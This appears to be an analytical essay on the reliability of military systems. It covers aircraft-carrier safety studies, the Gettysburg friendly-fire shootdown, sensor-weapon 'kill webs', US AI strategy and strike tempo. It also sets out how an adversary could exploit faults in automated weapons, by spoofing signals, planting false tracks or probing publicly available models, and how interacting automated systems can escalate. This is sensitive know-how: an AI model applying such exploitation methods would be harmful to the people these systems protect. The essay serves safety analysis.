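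Full diversity makes most sense for a few critical functions, such as the software that enforces a weapon's boundaries or stops an attack. These programs are small enough for separate teams to write and test. For the rest of the weapon's software, a force can get some of the benefit by installing each update on a small part of the fleet first. The fleet runs two versions for a few weeks, so a fault in the new one cannot affect every weapon during that time. The old version has to remain safe to use until it is replaced, and the two versions have to work together on the same network.

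## Field studies of aircraft carriers and the effect of automation

Much of high-reliability theorists' evidence that people can catch one another's errors comes from American aircraft carriers. In the mid-1980s the Berkeley researchers followed USS Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, Todd La Porte, a former Marine Corps pilot, arranged their places on board.

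Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, were surprised that an aircraft carrier could work so well despite the danger and its young, fast-changing crew. Jets took off and landed on a short, moving runway, close to fuel and live bombs, and many of the sailors around them were about twenty years old. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months, and half the officers left each year.

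The researchers thought the main reason was constant training, with nearly everyone on board learning one job while teaching another. Long-serving chief petty officers moved between similar ships and brought knowledge that nobody had written down. The researchers also came to see turnover as an advantage, because newcomers questioned routines that a settled crew might have followed carelessly. This is plausible, but they had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison.

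### One landing

A jet landing on a carrier lowers a hook to catch one of several steel cables stretched across the deck. An arresting-gear engine below deck controls how hard each cable pulls back, and sailors must set it for the aircraft's weight. If the weight setting is too high, the cable can tear out the hook, and if it is too low, the jet may roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

On the ships that Rochlin and colleagues studied, separate teams in separate compartments set four engines by hand for each landing. The control tower and the landing signal officers, who guide pilots down, both repeated the settings aloud. Up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening. The researchers first heard only chatter, but later realised that experienced sailors were listening for any departure from the routine and reacted almost at once. In a 1993 article, Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts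 called this "heedful interrelating", meaning that people do their own jobs with constant attention to how those jobs fit with everyone else's.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck who saw a serious problem had a duty to stop flight operations without asking anyone first. Superiors might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong and often praised them publicly for being right. Officers likewise argued out the next day's flight plan between units and rarely needed a superior to settle the matter.

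Enterprise made its 250,000th landing in April 1987, while the researchers were aboard. Those landings had required about a million engine settings, and no recorded error had cost an aircraft. That record is still compatible with an error rate of three in a million. Experienced sailors recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. The researchers used this to estimate a rate of about one error per million settings, or one per 250,000 landings.

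The figure is impressive, though it depends on memory. The Navy also kept no record of wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody can say whether the dozen listeners caught many mistakes or the teams at the engines seldom made any.

The wider safety record is similarly ambiguous. Flight Safety Australia cites Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, a fall of 99 per cent. These are counts rather than rates, and the Navy had far more aircraft in 1954. Carriers also gained angled decks, better landing lights and radar control of approaches in the decades after the Second World War, so the crews' habits can't explain the whole decline.

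### What the critics say the studies left out

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticized both schools in *Organization Studies*. Dulac and colleagues later argued that carriers do not contradict Perrow, because flight operations are neither complex nor tightly coupled in his sense. The crews thoroughly understood their technology, which had changed slowly. A pilot who could not land had other options, such as waiting or going elsewhere.

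The critics also point out that the researchers sailed in peacetime. A captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences, so safety seldom conflicted with the mission. The junior sailor could stop a landing, which was a fairly simple decision, but he could not order anyone to do something risky.

Their other objection is that reliability is not the same as safety, because parts that all meet their specifications can still cause an accident together. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way. Its legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, as its programmers had specified. Conversely, an operator who breaks a bad rule to prevent an accident is acting unreliably but safely.

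The high-reliability researchers had already answered part of this criticism. Rochlin and colleagues had written that carriers faced the sharpest conflict between safety and performance of any organisation they studied. They also reported that no two carriers were quite alike and that probably nobody in the Navy knew every task on one. This seems closer to Perrow's account of complexity than the critics allow. The researchers expected commanders to accept more risk in war, so they were not promising that a peacetime record would last. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book, concedes that the original studies covered parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole.

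The critics are right about slack, since an aircraft that can abort a landing and try again is much easier to keep safe than one that can't. Their evidence about war is weaker. They found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and in combat, and they described the accident rate for carrier landings as relatively high without giving a figure. They also cited the grounding of Enterprise, one of the two ships the school used as models, as a sign of combat stress, although Rochlin and colleagues had connected it with the pressure of work during a demanding exercise.

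### The Gettysburg shootdown

In December 2024 the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts began fighting Houthi forces from the Red Sea. Early on 22 December, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which directed the group's air defences, mistook two of the carrier's own F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the Navy's inquiries into this and three later accidents. The Navy blacked out many passages in the released inquiry reports.

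The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships in the group it was defending, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A strike group official complained to investigators that an earlier joint exercise had lasted only two days, which left no time to try another method when one failed.

That night several sources of information failed or faded together:

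- Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours in the evening.
- The cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat information center and did not know about the fault.
- The crew had to reduce the cruiser's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own set.
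- The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, and commanders gave some of the jets a new task, defending the ships.

People on the cruiser Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled two that were still in the air as "unknown", and then as missiles. The crew of the first jet saw the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The cruiser fired at the second jet ninety-two seconds later, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred*. That missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser's crew nearly fired at a third jet, but somebody on board yelled "abort".

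Others had noticed by then. The strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on what was supposed to be a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet Seck reports that the battle watch captain, who was supposed to oversee the fighting for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. In a pilot's account in The Aviationist's *Let’s Examine the Pilots’ Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024), however, a landing signal officer alerted the carrier's captain, who immediately told all ships to abort their missiles. Both accounts may be accurate, because they describe different officers, but the carrier captain's order did not make up for the battle watch captain's silence.

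### What the investigators found

The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for challenging a mistake firmly enough to stop it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes this finding and adds that the investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. They put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent".

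Some of the sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours. The crew had also relied too much on information from the ship's equipment, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The IFF software problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in the Aegis system.

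Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its findings. He claimed that the ship had received its software with serious undisclosed faults. One operator, he wrote, identified the jet correctly from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. He also wrote that a woman on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but did not insist. The Navy's summary does not confirm these details, and Eyer plainly sympathised with the captain. If he is right about the button, the case shows that automation can stop a crew from overhearing one another's reports. A dozen people would have heard this one on the flight deck of 1987, but on Gettysburg it disappeared without anyone else knowing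 about it.

Each school can cite this accident as evidence. Perrow would point to the radar, the data link, the IFF set and the change of shift, none of which alone would have brought down a jet. But the crew had known about some of these faults for weeks, and the investigators thought people had time to intervene, which counts against his explanation.

High-reliability theorists would reply that the group had not practiced together as much as their theory requires. That explanation is usually too easy to give after an accident, but it is more credible here because Rochlin and colleagues had made the point decades earlier. They saw the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training to save money, and the risks rose visibly as the crew tried to catch up during a difficult exercise.

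The accident casts more doubt on whether an organisation can adopt these habits by instruction. Scharre wrote in his 2018 book *Army of None* that the Navy had brought high-reliability practices to its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser, and the investigators noted that the Navy had trained and certified the group's sailors in backing one another up. During the accident, the sailors did so too late and too quietly. One shootdown is not enough to estimate how often such failures occur, however, and Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy vessels more than 200 times since October 2023.

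### The strike group's other accidents

On 12 February 2025 the Truman hit a merchant ship near Port Said, Egypt, while travelling too fast at night in crowded waters. Nobody was seriously hurt, but investigators estimated that an impact 100 feet further forward would probably have broken into a compartment where 120 sailors were asleep, according to WVTF.

On 28 April the carrier turned sharply to avoid a ballistic missile. Nobody had announced the turn, and sailors in the hangar had just untied an F/A-18 to move it. The jet's brakes failed, and it rolled into the sea with the tractor towing it. The ship had turned more steeply before without losing an aircraft, and the investigators thought the jet would probably have stayed on board if the bridge had warned the hangar. This is a small system accident of the kind Perrow describes. A brake failure, a routine move and a sensible evasive turn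 combined, and each group could see only its own part.

On 6 May an arresting cable failed as another F/A-18 landed. The crew ejected safely, but the jet was lost. Sailors had reassembled part of the arresting gear incorrectly that morning, and a sailor assigned to check the work had probably not looked at it. Many understood little about how the gear worked, and fatigue had led them to take shortcuts.

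That accident involved the same kind of equipment that the Berkeley researchers had used as their best example of overlapping checks. The checks they described covered the settings, which people spoke aloud, and would not have revealed a badly assembled damper. Only an inspector at the machine could have found that fault, so in practice the damper's assembly had at most one check.

The Navy told reporters that it had 18,000 unfilled posts at sea. It had introduced stricter rest rules after two fatal destroyer collisions in 2017, but a retired captain who worked on the rules told WVTF that carrier groups did not have to follow them in the same way. The Truman lost three aircraft during its deployment. Kirk Lippold, a former destroyer commander, told Task & Purpose that a carrier normally loses no more than one.

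These accidents support the critics' claim that peacetime studies provide little evidence about safety in combat. The practices may still help under fire, since one shouted word probably saved the third jet, but the accidents show that they depend on sleep, full crews and time together, which become scarce in a long campaign.

### Who notices when machines do the work

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich proposes applying the carriers' practices to software. He argues that in dangerous work, people and AI must together form a high-reliability organisation. The software should monitor its own behaviour, the people around it and the surroundings for anything abnormal. It should combine several different models, so that an error in one does not make the whole system's output wrong, and it should identify the right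 person to consult about a problem. The article is a short proposal and reports no experiments.

An automated monitor doesn't tire after nine hours, and it can retain information across shift changes. On Gettysburg, a simple program that tracked the condition of the IFF equipment could have warned the new shift not to rely on it. But any such monitor would need information independent of the IFF results, as the listeners on the flight deck had, because one that relied on them would have repeated the crew's mistake.

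Automated weapons may also leave people with less to overhear. If two weapons exchange a target in a burst of data, a sailor who has doubts hears nothing to react to. Designers could have the weapons announce their most important steps, such as every change from "unknown" to "hostile", in a form that several people can follow. The announcements would have to be few, or listeners would stop paying attention.

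### Who may stop the action

Dietterich also wants software to monitor the human team for overconfidence and inattention, and to be able to halt operations when it finds them, as a junior sailor on deck can.

Automatically breaking off when a fault is detected works well for landings. In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet, landed twice on the carrier USS George H.W. Bush. On its third approach it detected a fault in a navigation computer, broke off and flew to an airfield ashore. It could do this safely because it had fuel and another place to land.

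Air defence is different, because the missile keeps coming after the crew stops shooting. A machine that halted the whole defence whenever the crew seemed careless could lose the ship. The machine could more safely hold fire on one doubtful target while the rest of the defence carried on, as the shout of "abort" did. Even then, somebody has to decide beforehand how much doubt should stop it from firing, and so has to face the always/never dilemma.

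Scharre writes that one role of a person in a weapon system is to act as a fail-safe, stepping in if the machine goes wrong or circumstances change. People in the Truman group had the information and authority to step in, but the battle watch captain let almost five minutes pass. A crew firing once every 92 seconds could take three more shots in that time, and an automated system firing every ten seconds could take thirty.

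A mistaken engagement may also be harder to notice if nobody is on board the target. The first jet that Gettysburg hit was serving as a refuelling tanker, and the Navy is developing an uncrewed aircraft, the MQ-25, to take over that job. Nobody would die if one were shot down, but a pilot can see a missile turn and radio a warning. An uncrewed tanker could give a comparable warning only if its designers had provided for one and its data link was working.

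### Where slack comes from

Dietterich also argues that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. He compares two uses of face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events, where it correctly picked out 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers there could check each alarm before acting, but an officer using the same software in a body camera could not do so while facing somebody who might be armed.

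An air-defence crew with a minute to decide is in a position closer to the second officer's. Under Dietterich's rule, its commanders would have to keep some automated functions switched off until the crew was ready for them, which would require someone to admit that it was not ready. Rochlin and colleagues noticed in 1987 that the Navy was reluctant to admit this kind of problem until very late. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote after the Gettysburg shootdown that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

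Layered defences can also give a crew more time to think. A ship with guns and decoys behind its long-range missiles can wait for a second look at a doubtful target, because it will have another chance to stop a real one. Automation can add to that time by identifying objects sooner. The commander decides whether the crew gets those extra seconds to think, and may prefer to use them to fire earlier or handle more targets at once.

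## What military plans for linked sensors and weapons would change

American plans for linking sensors to weapons emphasize speed. The plans show what officials intend but not how the equipment or its users will behave, and officials have already moved away from the original aim of connecting everything.

### From chains to webs

A kill chain is the series of steps between noticing a target and attacking it. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) describes it as sensing, deciding and acting. The American services usually list six steps: find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, fire, and assess the result. In a fixed chain, one sensor serves one weapon through one command post, much as a Patriot battery's radar guides its own missiles. In a kill web, any suitable sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon.

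The main American attempt to link sensors and weapons is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which the Pentagon began in 2019. It aims to connect the services on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The Pentagon later included allies and added "Combined" to the name. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) explains that this is a concept, and that the services and regional commands still develop their own systems. Analysts now often read several screens and retype the information into another system, which the military calls "swivel chair" analysis. The Pentagon wants software to merge the data instead.

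DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a more radical idea called mosaic warfare. Burns, who directed its Strategic Technology Office until 2018, coined the term with his former deputy, Dan Patt. Burns compared existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, each made for one place in one picture. He wanted weapons to be more like tiles, which a commander could assemble into a force for one battle and rearrange for the next. Four F-16s might fly behind four cheap drones carrying different sensors or weapons. On the ground, a robot might find a tank and send the tank's position to a launcher in the rear. Burns admitted that this wasn't yet possible, partly because the equipment could not exchange that kind of information.

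### What 500 routes carry

Suppose a force has ten sensors, five command posts and ten weapons. If it ties each sensor to one weapon, and each post handles two pairs, there are ten routes from detection to attack. If it links every sensor to every weapon through every post, there are 10 × 5 × 10 = 500. Patt saw the added routes as a great strength because the enemy would face so many possible attacks, but mistakes can also spread through the same connections.

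| | Ten fixed chains | Fully connected web |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from a sensor to a weapon | 10 | 500 |
| Routes left after the enemy destroys one command post | 8 | 400 |
| Weapons still usable after that loss | 8 | 10 |
| Weapons that one sensor's false report can reach | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a given weapon receives a false report on a given day | 1% | 9.6% |

The last row assumes that each sensor independently produces a convincing false report on one day in a hundred, and that nobody catches it. The real difference would be smaller, because some weapons would be out of range of the reported target.

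A web copes well with the loss of a command post because the post goes silent and the others take over its work. A sensor that sends false reports still seems to be working, so the other parts go on using its data. Patt told Magnuson that "it doesn't matter what the enemy does", because the force will still have ways to complete a kill chain. His claim is reasonable for destroyed equipment, but it doesn't cover false data.

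In *Distributed Kill Chains*, O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons looked for lessons about mosaic warfare in the human immune system. The comparison also illustrates the danger, because an immune system can survive the loss of huge numbers of cells but attacks the body's own healthy tissue in autoimmune disease.

### How a false track would travel

Suppose a coastal radar misclassifies a fishing boat as an enemy missile boat. The table shows how this error would move through a fixed chain and through a fast, highly automated web, and where a person or a delay could stop it.

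| Step | Fixed chain | Fast web |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar's operator may doubt the classification | Software publishes the track, and the operator may be watching several other sensors |
| Passing it on | An analyst retypes the report, which takes time and gives the analyst a chance to question it | All five command posts receive the track almost at once, without anyone handling it |
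| Comparison | The command post may have no other view of the boat | Software can check other sensors, which may show a fishing boat |
| Choosing a weapon | The attack stops if the one available battery is busy or out of range | Software looks for another weapon |
| Approval | One commander, who knows this radar's weaknesses, decides | Any of five commanders may approve, perhaps without knowing which radar produced the track |
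| Firing | The crew may look at the boat before shooting | A crew or the weapon's own sensor may look again, if there is time |
| Correction | One call to one battery may be enough | The correction must reach every post and weapon that received the track |

Linking sensors and weapons removes the delay while an analyst retypes data and the chance that the only weapons battery will be busy. Nobody designed either as a safeguard, and people also make mistakes when they retype data. Linking also allows one sensor's data to be compared with that of others, which could be a better check than any it removes.

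This comparison helps only if the other sensors detected the boat independently. In a web, one report can travel by several paths and look like several reports. Suppose one in a hundred boats in the area is hostile, and a hostile boat is ten times as likely as a harmless one to be reported as a missile boat. The first report raises the chance that this boat is hostile from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. A second independent report raises it to 50 per cent, and a third to 91 per cent. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the chance is still 9 per cent, but software that counts them separately will calculate 91 per cent.

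NORAD had a simpler version of this problem in November 1979, when the same simulated attack appeared at three command posts. Engineers can reduce the risk by labeling every track with a record of the sensor it came from. That record has to stay attached whenever the data pass from one service's equipment to another's.

### The case for the web

Perrow's criteria support the case for building webs of sensors and weapons. A web is more loosely coupled than a fixed chain because it has many routes to the same result and its commanders can substitute one drone for another.

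The planners make a similar argument. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a study for DARPA that proposed mosaic warfare as a way to eliminate single points of failure, such as critical data links. According to a presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association, the approach gives up some efficiency to keep more options open. In Perrow's terms, those options are slack, which would be valuable against an enemy that attacks the links. Such attacks are central to the Chinese concept of systems destruction warfare. The Hudson Institute groups that concept with mosaic warfare because both focus on the opponent's ability to make decisions.

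Connections also carry information that prevents mistakes. With alternative links, ships and aircraft might have kept sharing their positions when Link 16 went down on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown.

However, Perrow also asked whether a process can be delayed. *Mosaic Warfare*, a 2020 study that Patt co-wrote for CSBA, a Washington research institute, proposes to win by deciding faster and better than the enemy instead of wearing down its forces. Spare routes would help little if that speed left people no time to choose between them.

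A commander could instead use the web to be more careful, by requiring two independent sensors to agree before an attack. A fixed chain can't do this because it has no second sensor. With this check, the web could be safer than the chains it replaces, but it could be more dangerous if commanders use its connections only to attack sooner.

Temporary combinations are also hard to test fully. With the ten sensors, five posts and ten weapons, a commander could form 45 × 5 × 45 = 10,125 different groups of two sensors, one post and two weapons. Testers could cover every pair of parts with far fewer trials, but many of the full groups would work together for the first time in battle. In October 1962, American forces linked alarms and radars in ways nobody had tried before, and false warnings followed.

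### How far the plans have got

A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely consider connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter" unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the Pentagon instead set out twelve functions that its systems should perform, such as following targets from one domain to another and choosing the best course of action. But GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress.

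Most of the obstacles are mundane, such as incompatible data formats, contractors' proprietary software, and secrecy rules that slow the exchange of information. Even if Australia and Japan each share data with the United States, American officials can't put both on the same network unless the two countries also agree to share with each other. All three recommendations GAO made in April 2025 were still open in July 2026. According to the Washington Times (2026), another GAO review described how a system for coordinating attacks across the services languished after prototyping with Indo-Pacific Command. These barriers limit how far a false track can spread, but they would also slow a correction.

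The Army has a more definite programme, Next Generation Command and Control, which would give its units shared data and a shared picture of the battlefield. It hopes to equip eleven divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, though GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that it had no detailed schedule. After an exercise in January and February 2026, Army testers called the communications links resilient but noted that the exercise had not fully stressed them. Later events will test how the data layer works when communications are poor or blocked. The Army is also trying two software prototypes in separate divisions. If it keeps both, a fault in one is less likely to affect the whole Army.

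The Pentagon is moving its regional commands towards a single product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers thousands of streams of data and displays a digital map. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that American forces already use it in every regional command. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made it a permanent programme. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion for joint command software, over $1.5 billion of it for Maven. The Pentagon had planned to spend about $240 million on the same budget line the year before.

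The budget documents describe putting command software on "a single pane of glass", which would make it easier for commanders to see the same information. But if all five command posts run the same software, each of the 500 routes passes through a copy of it. A fault in how that software merges tracks could then mislead commanders at all five posts, however many sensors and weapons are connected to them.

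### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven projects. One, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That phrase could cover anything from software that recommends a target to software that sends orders to a weapon.

Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define "imperfect alignment", which could mean AI that departs from its users' intentions or officials who have not all agreed. The strategy requires project leaders to report monthly on how quickly they deploy and operate their systems. It lists testing and certification policies among the "blockers" to remove if they inhibit rapid fielding, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law.

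He also wants the military to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That would leave testers little time to repeat trials on each new model, and any fault they missed would reach every level of command. Other parts of the strategy could make the force more adaptable. Programme managers must use modular designs that let them replace components quickly, and one project will expand the use of simulation.

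The strategy may change practice less than its language suggests. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), it is the Pentagon's third plan for accelerating AI in four years, and it repeats a four-year-old goal of making data centrally available. Planned efforts on responsible AI have also fallen behind. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of 64 were incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. KJZZ reported that four of the ten project officials in GAO's October survey said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI.

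### The pace of strikes on Iran

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, gives some indication of how fast American forces can already operate. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, claimed more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. New Kerala's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* gives the figure as part of the Pentagon's account of its own campaign, but NTD's *US Strikes More Than 1,000 Targets in Iran on First Day* (2026) credits American and Israeli forces together.

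Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that American forces had hit nearly 2,000 targets in less than 100 hours, according to Israel National News. Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026) says the command later claimed more than 5,000 targets in ten days. Kurdistan24 also reports a first-month total of more than 12,300. These totals average about 500 targets a day over the first ten days and about 400 a day over the month.

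All these numbers come from one side in the war, and they measure strikes, not the time spent deciding on each one. Planners can choose headquarters and missile sites weeks in advance, and many aircraft can attack at once. There could therefore be a strike every 86 seconds whether planners spent hours on each target or almost no time.

The totals also do not show how much AI contributed. Central Command had access to Maven, and before the war it had told GAO that methods from a Pentagon data-sharing experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets a day. Software therefore probably helped with the campaign, but this evidence does not show how many targets it selected or how many of those were wrong.

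The targeting team of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and corps officials told GAO that advanced AI might raise this to 5,000. If one target in a hundred were wrong at either pace, the errors human reviewers would need to catch would rise from about one every two days to 50 a day.

Checking each of 55 targets for five minutes takes one person less than five hours. Checking 5,000 takes about 417 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 52 people. An army could find 52 people, but they would also need the training and authority to overrule the software, and commanders would have to delay each attack until the check was finished.

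## Enemies as a cause of accidents

Perrow developed his theory by studying power plants, aircraft and ships, where everyone involved wants the technology to work. Many of the best-documented failures of military systems were also not caused by an enemy. Examples include the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979, the slowed clock in the Patriot system and the transfer of steering on the USS John S. McCain.

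Scharre argues that war removes this condition, because armed forces build their systems to fight an opponent who wants those systems to fail. He lists six ways this adds to the possible failures. Commanders have incomplete information because the enemy hides what it is doing. Events speed up as each side tries to act first. Opposing systems may react to each other in ways that neither side foresaw. The enemy can also hack a weapon's software, send it false signals, or learn how it usually behaves and exploit that.

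The Soviet false alarm of 1983 illustrates the first two difficulties. Moscow and Washington had a hotline, so Soviet leaders could have asked whether the United States had launched missiles. Scharre points out that the answer would have been useless, because an American government that had launched them would have denied it. Operators at a power plant, by contrast, can call the manufacturer and expect an honest reply.

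Commanders want a weapon to behave predictably so that they know when it is safe to use, but an enemy who watches it for long enough can predict its actions too. If a missile always attacks a certain kind of radar, the enemy can choose where it lands by switching on a cheap transmitter that imitates that radar.

### Perrow on deliberate attack

In his 2007 book *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow treated deliberate attack as a third source of disaster, alongside nature and industry. A tornado, an industrial accident or a terrorist's bomb could release the chlorine from a ninety-ton tank car in a city. He therefore wanted society to keep dangerous materials, people and economic power in smaller concentrations. He thought Americans exaggerated the terrorist threat, and wrote that he would recommend the same changes even if it disappeared. *Risky business*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*,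 agreed that most measures against natural and industrial disasters would also reduce the harm from an attack.

Perrow's *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2011) came closer to Scharre's point. Perrow cited an estimate that 70 per cent of cybersecurity incidents were inadvertent, and noted that such incidents happen at random while a strategic adversary can choose its targets. He argued that "integrated" software, whose parts depend closely on one another, makes both inadvertent incidents and attacks worse, because errors spread through it and an intruder who gets into one part can reach the rest. He preferred modular software, in which separate parts communicate only through narrow connections that engineers can test and guard.

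Perrow's main example was industrial control software that was reliable until companies linked it to their office computers. A military could repeat this mistake in a kill web by connecting a well-protected missile launcher to a poorly protected maintenance computer.

Perrow's later work narrows the gap that Scharre describes but does not close it. He was writing about power grids, chemical stores and computer networks, which an enemy may attack but which are not used to fight back. Among his remedies, smaller concentrations limit the damage whatever the cause, but making a fault rarer may do little to stop someone who is looking for it.

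### When somebody is looking for the fault

Suppose an air-defence weapon mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million encounters, when a stray radio pulse happens to arrive at the wrong moment. An enemy who discovers this can send the pulse deliberately. If the enemy does so in a share *a* of encounters, and the pulse always works, the error rate rises from *p* to

*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*.

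With *p* at one in a million, the enemy's share soon matters far more than the weapon's original reliability.

| Encounters in which the enemy sends the pulse | Average mistakes in two million encounters |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 202 |
| 1 in 100 | about 20,000 |

Operators would switch the weapon off long before the last figure, but they might lose several aircraft first. The limits that testers calculate from error-free trials do not apply here, because they hold only if encounters in war resemble a random sample of those in the tests.

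Repairs also protect less against an enemy than the fall in accidental errors suggests. Suppose the one-in-a-million rate comes from ten separate faults, each triggered once in ten million encounters. If engineers remove nine of them, accidental errors fall by 90 per cent, but an enemy can still exploit the tenth.

An enemy can also create the coincidences on which Perrow's theory depends. For example, if a mistaken shootdown requires four independent conditions, each present 1 per cent of the time, all four will coincide in one encounter in 100 million. If the enemy can create two of them at will, by jamming the data link and interfering with the IFF equipment, the rate rises to one in 10,000. Both systems had problems on the night USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18, and an enemy might be able to cause similar problems deliberately.

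How soon an enemy finds a fault depends heavily on access to the weapon's software. An enemy with a copy of it and a computer that runs a thousand trials a second would take about 17 minutes on average to find a one-in-a-million fault by random search. An enemy who could only watch the weapon in use might never find it. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) warn in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that developers may give enemies this access by building weapons on publicly available image-recognition models. Developers usually retrain only a small part of such a model for its military task, so weaknesses an enemy finds in the public version are likely to remain.

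Exploiting a fault is also risky for the enemy. Sending the pulse may reveal the transmitter's position, and the first success may alert engineers to the fault. A careful enemy would therefore save the pulse for an important battle, so the weapon could have an excellent record until then.

### Two forces that have never met

Engineers can test a weapon against known decoys and jamming, but not against the enemy's actual software, because neither side is likely to share its algorithms, a point Scharre makes about competitors in general.

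In a hypothetical exchange, one country patrols a disputed strait with armed drones, and its rival has an automated missile battery on an island. If a targeting radar locks on to a drone, the drone jams it and calls two others to help. If the drones detect a missile launch, they attack the launcher. The battery switches on a second radar when something jams the first, and fires if three or more aircraft approach while the jamming continues.

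| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | During a routine check, the battery's radar locks on to a drone |
| 1 second | The drone jams the radar and calls two others |
| 3 seconds | The battery turns on its second radar, and the drone jams that too |
| 50 seconds | The other drones arrive, so the battery detects three aircraft approaching under jamming and fires |
| 52 seconds | The drones detect the launch and fire at the battery |

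Every part worked as designed, and each rule is a sensible defence on its own. The drones' developers may have tested them against radars that stopped tracking them when jammed, and the battery's developers may have tested it against real attacks. Supervisors on each side would have less than a minute to intervene, and the first thing the battery's crew noticed would probably be the jamming, which looks hostile.

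Testers could look for such loops by simulating many possible opponents. Twenty unknown yes-or-no features of the other side's rules would give about a million versions to try, which would take around three hours at a hundred simulated exchanges a second. But the list may omit the important feature, and the opponent may change its software the following week.

Either country could break this chain of events alone, without knowing anything about the other's software. The drones could withdraw when a radar locks on to them, or the battery could wait for a person to approve the launch. But the country that made the change would alone bear the risk that a bluff drives its drones from the strait or that its battery waits too long during a real attack.

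Scharre's closest real example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. According to the regulators' first report, an automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted to its sales. Researchers disputed this account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an enforcement official said he had contributed significantly to the conditions behind the crash. It is therefore unclear how far the programs reacted to one another by accident and how far somebody exploited the way they behaved.

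Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too fast. They halted trading more than a thousand times on one day in August 2015. Scharre observes that nobody can call a similar halt in a war. He compares a person who must approve each attack to a circuit breaker, but in the exchange over the strait that person would help only if the weapons had to wait for an answer.

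Rivals could agree to limit their automated responses, but they would struggle to check that the other side had complied. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with checking compliance with the treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile. The SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons. There is no comparable measurement for AI that all experts would accept.

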